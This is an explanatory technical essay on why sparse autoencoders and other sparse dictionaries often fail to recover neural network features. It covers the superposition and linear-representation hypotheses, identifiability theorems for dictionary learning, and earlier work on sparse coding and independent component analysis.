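# Why sparse dictionaries of neural network features fail: the structure of networks or immature methods

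## What sparse dictionaries are and how they fail

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions from which researchers reconstruct a neural network's internal states, using only a few directions for each state. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Its most common form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers have applied to language models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They hoped that each direction would correspond to one property that the network represents, such as a language, a place or a kind of programming mistake. Many directions seem to, but which directions are found depends on the random start of training and the size of the dictionary. The reconstruction also misses part of the network's state, and simpler methods often do better on practical tasks. Researchers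 disagree on whether these problems are due to immature methods or are a sign that networks are not made up of such directions.

### Activations, features and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. After each layer, its state is a list of numbers called the activation vector. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries. Inside some layers, each entry is the output of one neuron. In language models, the same neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it "polysemantic", so trying to interpret the network one neuron at a time mostly fails.

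Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, looked for directions instead of neurons. Their linear representation hypothesis has two parts: an activation breaks down into features that one can understand separately, and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. In symbols,

$$h(x) \approx \rho_1(x)\,w_1 + \rho_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots + \rho_d(x)\,w_d$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for the input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its direction. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from their strengths to the vector is linear. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model starts: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect such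 a code. A layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron can pick up a feature from the layer before in a single step if the feature has a direction, and needs more steps if the code is more tangled.

Features are hard to define. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the last definition, which it describes as slightly circular.

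How much of a network must be linear for the hypothesis to hold? Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features that a network uses are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples. The weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. Sparse dictionaries rest on a claim between the two: that there is a set of directions such that every activation is, up to a small error, a weighted sum of a few of them. Such a set is a sparse linear basis. (The word "basis" is loose here, since the set usually has far more members than the space has dimensions.)

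### Three features in two dimensions

A space of $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more than $m$ features in such a space, along directions that overlap.

An example in a plane shows how this can work. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same arrangement for colours, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). We can read a colour back by taking the dot product of the activation with that colour's direction and replacing negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.

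| Red, green, blue present | Activation | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU recovers a single colour exactly because it removes the negative overlaps with the other two. Two colours come back as the right pair at half strength. Three equal colours cancel, so no method of reading can distinguish them from no colour at all. Less extreme mixtures can also share an activation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red of strength 1/3 and a salmon with red 1, green 2/3 and blue 2/3 both map to (1/3, 0). Allowing at most two of the three colours at once gives every point of the plane exactly one reading, but the code then cannot represent salmon or white.

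The example also illustrates the difference between two claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), that the features have a linear representation and that a linear readout can recover them. In the plane, the first claim is true by construction, but the second is false if the readout uses only dot products. When only red is present, the dot products for green and blue are −1/2 instead of 0, and when more colours are present, the largest error rises to 1. The ReLU removes the error completely when one colour is present, but only partly or not at all when there are more.

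Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a tiny network two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a large network could in principle hold a vast number of rarely active features. These results don't establish that real networks do so, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far they carry over. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either, because, as Shi and colleagues observe, rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond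 to both features, even though the features still don't overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions of a trained network in advance. An SAE is a one-layer network that estimates them from a large sample of activations. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder computes from the activation $h$ a much longer vector $z$. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, the learned unit of the dictionary: $z_i$ is the latent's activation value, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value, adds the results and a constant, and so obtains the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to lower the loss

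$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over the sample. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent values, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much error one accepts in return for fewer active latents.

Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one input, small. A count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of the latents' values instead (the L1 penalty). They also fix the length of each decoder vector at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity, by shrinking all the values and lengthening the vectors to match. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, explains both the penalty and the length constraint. Some newer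 designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few latents on each input.

For a sense of scale, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 between 80 and 320. The usual measure of fit is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert_2^2}$$

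which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The number of latents is the researcher's choice. It is not an estimate of how many features the network has.

A latent is only a candidate for a feature, which is a property that the network itself is supposed to represent. To interpret a latent, a researcher or a second language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a description. Researchers can then check whether the description predicts when the latent is active on new text, or change the latent's value and see how the output changes. In the best-known case, which Lee and colleagues recall, researchers at Anthropic raised the value of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began writing about the bridge. A latent can pass the first check and fail the second, because its description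 may be accurate even if the network makes no use of its direction.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents therefore approximate a step of the network's computation, while an SAE's latents describe the network's activations at one point. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed transcoders for the blocks of neurons in a language model in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

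### Five failures

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a network had one true set of features and training found it, two SAEs that differ only in the seed would contain the same latents in a different order. In practice, comparing the angles between decoder vectors shows that some latents in one run have no close match in the other, which is called seed instability. This makes it hard to present an explanation that relies on a latent from a single run as a fact about the network. The two runs may still have captured the same information, since different pairs of directions can span the same plane. A decomposition is identifiable if the data determine it up to trivial changes such as reordering, and seed instability suggests that the SAE's decomposition may not be identifiable.

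Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent, such as mathematics, with several more specific ones, such as algebra and geometry. This may be harmless if it only adds detail, but a larger dictionary can also combine features that should be separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, cover every object with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active latent per object and so incur a lower sparsity penalty, even though the network represents only colour and shape. The paper defines a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic, and a "blue square" latent is not atomic because it combines a colour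 with a shape.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) illustrates it with a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words, but not on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", includes part of the "starts with S" direction in its decoder vector, so it can reconstruct the activation alone as well as the two latents could together. The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement whenever one feature implies another. The passages on which the general latent fires are all correct, so the missed cases show up only if someone looks for them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the latent as an alarm.

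The dictionary leaves out part of the activation, $h - \hat h$, which researchers call the residual or sometimes "dark matter". It may contain features too rare for training to pick up, errors in the values of latents whose directions are right, or structure that no sum of a few directions could capture. People who trace a computation through latents usually include the residual as an error term to keep the network's output unchanged, but some of the computation then passes through a term that nobody has interpreted. Even a small residual can contain something important, because squared error gives the most weight to whatever varies most, and a component that varies little can still have a large effect on the output.

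A final weakness is that latents often do worse than simple baselines on practical tasks, such as detecting a named concept in a model's activations or steering the model's behaviour. For detection, the baseline is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels to read one property. For steering, it is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The comparison with probes is not quite even, because a probe, unlike an SAE, is trained on labelled examples of the concept, and an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to name. Still, if a latent were the network's own feature for the concept, one would expect it to detect that concept well.

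### Four explanations

The most hopeful view is that networks do have a sparse linear basis and SAEs miss it because the methods are immature, with something wrong in the loss, the encoder or the amount of training. One such flaw has already been fixed. The L1 penalty falls when latent values shrink, even if the same latents stay active, so early SAEs systematically underestimated those values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed this bias by separating the decision whether a latent fires from the estimate of how strongly it fires, and applying the penalty only to the decision. Chanin and colleagues also showed that absorption occurs in artificial data whose features are all linear and sparse, so at least in that case the data are not the cause. But defenders of this view can always ask for one more improvement, so it is testable only if they specify what improvement should look like.

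But there may be no sparse linear basis to find. Lee and colleagues list language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle and numbers on a spiral. A curve or surface along which a continuous concept varies is called a concept manifold. A dictionary of single directions can only cover a manifold in pieces, with many latents that each cover a short stretch, and a larger dictionary makes the stretches shorter. Other parts of the activation may be dense, meaning they need many directions at once on most inputs. Shi and colleagues note, however, that a circle still lies in a flat plane. The objection therefore counts against single directions as the units but leaves open whether larger linear pieces would work.

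A more philosophical explanation is that features depend on the observer. Elhage and colleagues already conceded that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is really several hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%. This may mean that the question of whether the board is linearly represented has no answer until somebody picks the features. The result is equally consistent with the network having its own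 way of recording the board, which took researchers two attempts to find.

The last explanation is that SAEs decompose the wrong object. They decompose activations, which are the intermediate results of a computation, rather than the weights that carry it out. Shi and colleagues describe a problem that motivates this view. If feature directions overlap, the connection between two features computed from the weights also includes contributions from every other feature that overlaps with them, so the real connection is hard to isolate. The alternative is to split the weights into parameter components, which are weight vectors that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed to process any one input. A milder version of this view accepts decomposing activations, but not one layer at a time. This is the idea behind crosscoders, which are dictionaries that read several layers at once.

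More than one of these explanations could be true. A network might represent most concepts as sparse directions, which today's SAEs recover with avoidable absorption, and represent dates on curves that no SAE will recover. How finely to divide "mathematics" could still depend on the question being asked, and the weights might divide into parts more cleanly than the activations do. Each failure therefore has to be examined separately to see which explanation it supports. All four explanations predict that dictionaries will fail, so a failure alone is poor evidence for any one of them, but they differ in what they predict will happen when an experimenter changes something. The predictions below are mostly inferred from each position rather than stated by its defenders.

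| Explanation | Data with known features | Retraining | Better methods | Other units of decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature methods | Current SAEs miss sparse linear features that are there; improved ones recover nearly all of them | Runs agree more and more on individual latents as training improves | All five failures shrink together, and the residual keeps falling | Little gain over a well-trained SAE |
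| No sparse linear basis | SAEs can succeed on sparse directions but break down on curved or dense features | Runs agree on planes or larger regions, not on the latents inside them | Gains level off; bigger dictionaries cut curves into more pieces | Multi-dimensional units are fewer and more stable than single directions |
| Observer-relative features | SAEs can succeed, because the experimenter has fixed what counts as a feature; success need not carry over to real networks | Runs may agree under one set-up, but a new size, dataset or objective gives a different and equally good dictionary | Each improvement helps some purposes; no dictionary is best for all | Several units work, each for its own questions |
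| Wrong object of decomposition | In networks with known mechanisms, splitting the weights recovers them where activation dictionaries mislead | Parameter components recur, and their number settles, where latents multiply with dictionary size | Reconstruction improves without a better account of the computation | Parameter components predict the effects of interventions better than latents do |

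## Mathematical conditions for a unique sparse decomposition

An SAE can find a network's features only if the network has a sparse linear basis, its activations uniquely determine that basis, and training finds it. If a basis exists but the activations don't determine it, another dictionary describes them equally well, and even a perfect training procedure may return that one. Mathematicians studied this problem, under the name of dictionary learning, well before anyone applied SAEs to language models.

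### When activations determine a dictionary

Suppose that every activation is exactly $h = As$. The $m$ columns of the matrix $A$ are the feature directions in a space of $n$ dimensions, and the vector $s$ holds the strengths of the features, at most $k$ of which differ from zero. The spark condition requires that

$$As = As' \;\Rightarrow\; s = s'$$

for all $s$ and $s'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries, so that no activation has two readings. Since $s$ and $s'$ together involve at most $2k$ features, this amounts to requiring that any $2k$ columns be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Almost every matrix with $n \ge 2k$ satisfies the condition, as Garfinkle and Hillar show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016). Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a dictionary with 80 to 320 active latents needs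 only 160 to 640, so there is room enough. But the directions in a trained network need not resemble random ones. Checking a large matrix is also impractical, because the problem is NP-hard: nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

The spark condition makes the codes unique if the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn the dictionary as well. Hillar and Sommer proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that the same condition also makes the dictionary unique if the samples are numerous and varied enough. Any dictionary of $m$ columns that reproduces the samples, with at most $k$ columns active on each, is then the original one up to the order and scaling of its columns.

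The argument is easy for $k = 1$. Each sample is a multiple of one feature direction, and the rival dictionary must reproduce it with a multiple of one of its own columns. Two features cannot share a column, because they would then be parallel and the spark condition would fail. So the rival dictionary has exactly one column for each feature, along the same line. For larger $k$, the samples in which the same $k$ features are active span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and $k$ columns of the rival dictionary must span it too. Each feature belongs to many such subspaces, and their overlaps determine the individual directions.

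Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an earlier version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem in 2006, but they had to assume that the alternative dictionary also satisfies the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer dropped that assumption, so their theorem covers any dictionary of the right size that an algorithm returns.

The theorem's guarantee requires a great deal of data. One version calls for $k+1$ random samples for every possible combination of $k$ features. With 100 features and three active at a time, there are 161,700 combinations, so about 650,000 samples are enough. With 73,728 features and 80 active, there are more than $10^{270}$ combinations, and no text corpus could contain them all. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, so real data may determine a dictionary with far fewer samples, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

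Real activations are also not exact sums, but Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noisy data. If another dictionary reproduces every sample up to a small enough error, its columns differ from the true ones by at most a constant times that error. The other dictionary may have too many columns, but the guarantee then covers only some of the features. For example, suppose 1,024 features are arranged in a 32 by 32 grid, and each sample uses features from only one row or column of the grid. A dictionary of 1,124 columns that reproduces enough such samples must contain at least 924 of the features. A similar guarantee holds for the dictionary that minimises the total number of active columns over all samples, an objective closer to that of an SAE's sparsity penalty.

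### Several features in one plane

Three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, so three features in one plane break the spark condition as soon as two features can be active at once. In the previous section's example, the three colours are 120 degrees apart, so red plus green gives the same activation as blue with strength −1. An SAE avoids this particular confusion because its latents cannot be negative.

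That only helps if the dictionary is known. If mixtures in all proportions occur, the activations cover the whole plane. One can then rotate the three directions together by any angle and still write every point as a non-negative combination of at most two of them, so the data determine the plane but not the directions inside it.

Whether features occur together matters more than whether their directions share a plane. If only one colour occurred at a time, the activations would lie on three rays and the directions would be obvious. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example of a dictionary that violates the spark condition but can still be determined from data. It has five perpendicular directions $e_1, \dots, e_5$ and a sixth, $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. Because $e_1 + e_3$ is the same vector as $v - e_5$, an activation could be decomposed in two ways. But if the six features are arranged in a ring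 and only neighbours occur together, $e_1$ and $e_3$ never do, which removes the ambiguity. By the same reasoning, seven directions for the days of the week could share a plane and still be determined if each token activated only one of them. If the network also used all the points in between, the data would not determine the directions.

### Why the objective can prefer absorption

Feature absorption can occur even if the spark condition holds. Suppose a parent feature with direction $p$ is active on 10% of tokens, and a child feature with direction $c$ is active on 2%, always together with the parent. Both have strength 1 when active. The true dictionary contains $p$ and $c$, while the absorbed dictionary contains $p$ and $p + c$, with only $p + c$ active when the child is present.

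| Token contains | Share of tokens | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so only sparsity distinguishes them, and the wrong one is sparser. It also has the lower L1 penalty. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and of length one, the decoder vector for $p + c$ must be scaled down to length one, so its latent must take the value $\sqrt 2$. The average penalty is then $0.08 + 0.02\sqrt 2 \approx 0.108$ for the absorbed dictionary and 0.12 for the true one. More data or better optimisation would not change this, and two runs with different seeds could learn exactly the same wrong dictionary.

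The uniqueness theorems don't apply when one feature (the child) occurs only with another (the parent), because the data are not varied enough. Garfinkle and Hillar require that, for each feature, the combinations containing it have only that feature in common, but all the combinations containing the child also contain the parent.

The absorbed dictionary loses its advantage when the two features vary independently. If the child is twice as strong as the parent, the activation is $p + 2c = 2(p + c) - p$, which needs a negative coefficient on $p$. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

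Peng and colleagues nevertheless predict that sufficiently large SAEs recover both parents and children. Their objective limits how many latents may be active on an input but does not reward using fewer. With a limit of two, the dictionaries in the table are equally good, so the prediction does not contradict the calculation. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest latents are closer to this objective than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Absorption can still occur in them, because when an input contains more features than the limit allows, merging two features makes room for another.

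### The amortisation gap

An SAE with the right dictionary must still compute which latents should be active. The best sparse code for an activation is found by searching over combinations of decoder vectors. An SAE replaces this search with one linear map and one nonlinearity, which are the same for every input. The difference between its codes and the best ones is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap cannot be zero if there are more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together.

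The proof considers $m$ inputs, each with a single feature active at strength 1. The encoder's outputs before the ReLU form a table with $m$ rows and $m$ columns. The diagonal entries must be 1, and the others must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them. When two features are active together, their rows add because the map is linear. Each active feature's own entry becomes 1 plus an off-diagonal entry, which equals 1 only if the off-diagonal entry is zero. Applying this to every pair leaves a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which has rank $m$. But the encoder's input has only $n$ dimensions, so the table's rank is at most $n$, which is smaller than $m$. For the three colours, the off-diagonal entries are −1/2, which is why red and green together came back at half strength.

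The theorem is a worst-case result about exact recovery of every possible code in a single pass. It does not imply that errors are large or common. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple encoders recover most randomly drawn codes, and the theorem does not apply to encoders that refine their answer in several steps.

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, the strengths estimated by an encoder with a hidden layer had a nearly 10% higher correlation with the true strengths than an SAE's did. On activations of GPT-2 Small, descriptions of the hidden-layer encoder's latents were much better at predicting when those latents would fire, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the SAE. They leave the reason for this difference open. A more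 powerful encoder is not sufficient, because training must also be good enough to find the optimal codes, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes.

### Proofs about training

None of the uniqueness theorems show that gradient descent finds the right dictionary. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that a modified training procedure finds it under strong conditions. Each activation must be a sum of a small, fixed number of features. The features must occur about equally often, be strong enough, and point in nearly perpendicular directions. They must also rarely occur together. When one feature is present, the chance that any given other feature is also present must be well below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 10,000 features, that means well below 1%. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery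 fell sharply as this chance approached the corresponding limit of about 6%.

Language seems unlikely to meet this condition. A feature for algebra presumably almost always occurs with a feature for mathematics, and in the absorption example this happens every time. Chen and colleagues also use a weak definition of identifiability, which allows another dictionary to split a feature into several narrower ones as long as some positive combination of them points in the original direction.

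The proof also simplifies training. It assumes that the feature directions are random, the encoder's constants are fixed and the SAE's output is so small that the latents learn independently of one another. Because of this last simplification, the bound requires roughly a million latents per feature if each input contains three equally strong features and each latent fires on 1% of inputs. In the matching simulations, where latents did influence one another, three or fewer per feature were enough. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the practical version of the procedure found more consistent latents than an SAE that keeps the $k$ largest values (TopK), but less consistent ones than an ordinary L1 SAE in three of four comparisons.

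Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) studied how training can fail even when the features are linear and sparse in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They found dictionaries that reach practically zero reconstruction error without containing any of the true features. This is compatible with the uniqueness theorems because their analysis measures only reconstruction error and lets several latents combine to reconstruct an input. Each input they consider has only one feature, so permitting only one latent per input would force the dictionary to contain the true features.

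They also proved that training has many spurious partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement as long as the same latents fire on the same features. Their simplest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires for both features, and its decoder vector points halfway between them. The other never fires, so it receives no gradient. Gradient descent stays at this point even though there are enough latents to represent each feature separately. Restarting dead latents can help, and it lowered the final loss in a test on Llama 3.1 8B.

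It is unclear how far this explains failures on real activations. The approximation behind the proofs assumes that, on average, at most one feature is active per input. Even the artificial data of Tang and colleagues have about ten, from 1,000 features that are each active 1% of the time. On these data, a variant of TopK found 84.8% of the features. When Tang and colleagues tied some latents to known feature directions during training, it found 89.4% of the remaining features. Information about a few features therefore helped the method find the others, but it could find most of them without that information.

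### Identifiability without known features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so no one can check directly whether a method has recovered them. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore define identifiability by comparing training runs. They call an SAE model nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data from the same source give almost the same decoder vectors and codes, after matching the order and signs of the latents. A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, a second encoder can reconstruct equally well with different latents active.

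They then give conditions under which both are nearly unique. The two SAEs must have low reconstruction error on almost all inputs. Their decoder vectors must satisfy a version of the restricted isometry property, which strengthens the spark condition by requiring a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors to have nearly the length it would have if they were perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues require this only for sets of latents that two actual inputs activate, so it can be measured. The codes must also be varied. In particular, no two latents may always occur together, which again excludes the absorption example.

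Three changes to a TopK SAE follow from this analysis. The first allows latents to take negative values, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty that pushes decoder vectors towards the isometry property, and the third uses an encoder that refines its code in five steps. The changes were tested one after another on artificial data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched decoder vectors.

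| Model | Code overlap, artificial data | Code overlap, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the full model is almost perfectly stable. Part of its improvement over TopK comes from the test's design, because the true strengths could be negative and TopK had only as many latents as there were directions. The gain from the multi-step encoder is more informative. Using the dictionaries learned with the simpler encoder, a standard search algorithm already found nearly the same codes in both runs, so the amortisation gap was a cause of instability here.

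On Pythia, the multi-step encoder gave the best reconstruction and the worst stability. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem, which would fit the view that the methods are immature. But Pythia's activations may not have a sparse basis, whereas the artificial data was built with one. Without a sparse basis, a more flexible encoder might have more equally good ways to describe the activations, which could produce the same result. The theorem can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because its guarantee becomes tight only as the error approaches zero. The errors on Pythia were far from zero, between 0.148 and 0.179 for activations of length one.

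### What is unverified, and why theorems cannot settle it

Nobody has verified the main assumptions for a language model. They include a fixed upper limit on how many features are active at once, feature directions that are distinct enough, and text that mixes the features in enough different combinations. Researchers can measure these properties in a learned dictionary, but the measurements describe its latents, which may differ from the features. The assumption about combinations is the most doubtful, because language is full of categories and subcategories. A violation would only remove the guarantee of a unique decomposition, not show that the features are absent or impossible to find.

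A uniqueness theorem also assumes that a sparse basis exists, so it cannot prove that one does. Without further limits, one trivially exists, because a dictionary with one column for every activation in the sample reconstructs each activation perfectly with one active latent. Garfinkle and Hillar observe this when they require a bound on dictionary size. The claim that a network has a sparse basis is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how large the dictionary may be, how many latents may be active and how much error is acceptable. Theorems don't supply these numbers for a particular network.

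Peng and colleagues accept this limitation. They prove that if an exact sparse basis exists and its features occur in all combinations, any smaller dictionary that is equally exact must sometimes use at least twice as many latents. They acknowledge that, because SAEs vary so much in practice, one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the premise. They respond with falsifiable predictions. They argue that if features exist, SAEs of increasing size should find the most common ones first and keep them.

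In tests on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, usually produced no shared directions across collections and never more than 15%. This is evidence that the shared latents reflect something in the representations rather than accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that they are the network's own features, because an objective that favors absorbed latents could produce the same ones at several sizes and on several datasets.

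## What sparse coding and independent component analysis found about learned bases

Sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA) are older methods closely related to the SAE. Sparse coding learns a dictionary and reconstructs each input from a few of its entries. ICA looks for directions along which the signals are statistically independent, meaning that the value along one gives no information about the values along the others. Researchers who applied these methods to photographs and brain recordings also had to ask whether the directions they found came from the data or from the method.

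### Edge filters from natural images

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation and size at a particular place. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparsity alone could produce such filters. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, small patterns that play the role of decoder vectors:

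$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Training minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients $a_i$, such as the sum of their absolute values. This is nearly the loss of an SAE, but instead of using an encoder, the algorithm searches for good coefficients for each patch separately, which avoids the amortisation gap.

Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from known parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs taken in the American Northwest. The vast majority became small, oriented edge patterns. The reconstructions explained 90% of the image variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly did not resemble the receptive fields of any known cells.

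Bell and Sejnowski (1997) got similar filters by maximising independence in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*. They trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches from four scenes. Several random starts gave qualitatively similar results.

The learned bases matched the cortex well but not exactly. Olshausen and Field's basis functions were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple cells' receptive fields are about twice as long as they are wide. Later comparisons found larger differences. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* reports that most units in sparse coding models are sharply tuned to one orientation, whereas cells in macaques range fairly evenly from sharp to broad tuning. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Ringach also observed important differences between ICA components and the receptive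 fields of macaque simple cells.

The shape of the filters is also weak evidence for any particular method. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse coding network all learned oriented filters from the same million patches. The three differed in how selectively their units responded, and the sparse coding network's units were the most selective.

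The experiments of 1996 and 1997 therefore showed that optimizing for sparsity or independence is enough to produce edge filters from natural images. They did not show that the cortex optimizes for either, or that edges are the units that make up images.

### When independence determines the directions

ICA assumes that the observed signals are $x = As$, where the sources $s$ are independent and the matrix $A$ mixes them. In its basic form, there are as many sources as signals. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines the task as finding the linear transformation that minimises the dependence between the outputs. It also gives conditions under which the answer is unique up to the order and scale of the sources. The main one is that at most one source is Gaussian.

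Two Gaussian sources show why this condition is needed. If both have variance 1, their joint density is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many samples is a round cloud. If someone rotates the cloud by 45 degrees, or by any other angle, nothing about it changes, and the rotated coordinates are just as independent as the original ones. No amount of data can identify the original axes.

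Now suppose that each source is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability. The samples lie on the four corners of a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

$$u_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

When $u_1$ is $\sqrt 2$, both sources must be +1, so $u_2$ must be 0. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and ICA can reject them, while PCA cannot because $u_1$ and $u_2$ are still uncorrelated and have equal variance. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that requiring independence removes this freedom to rotate.

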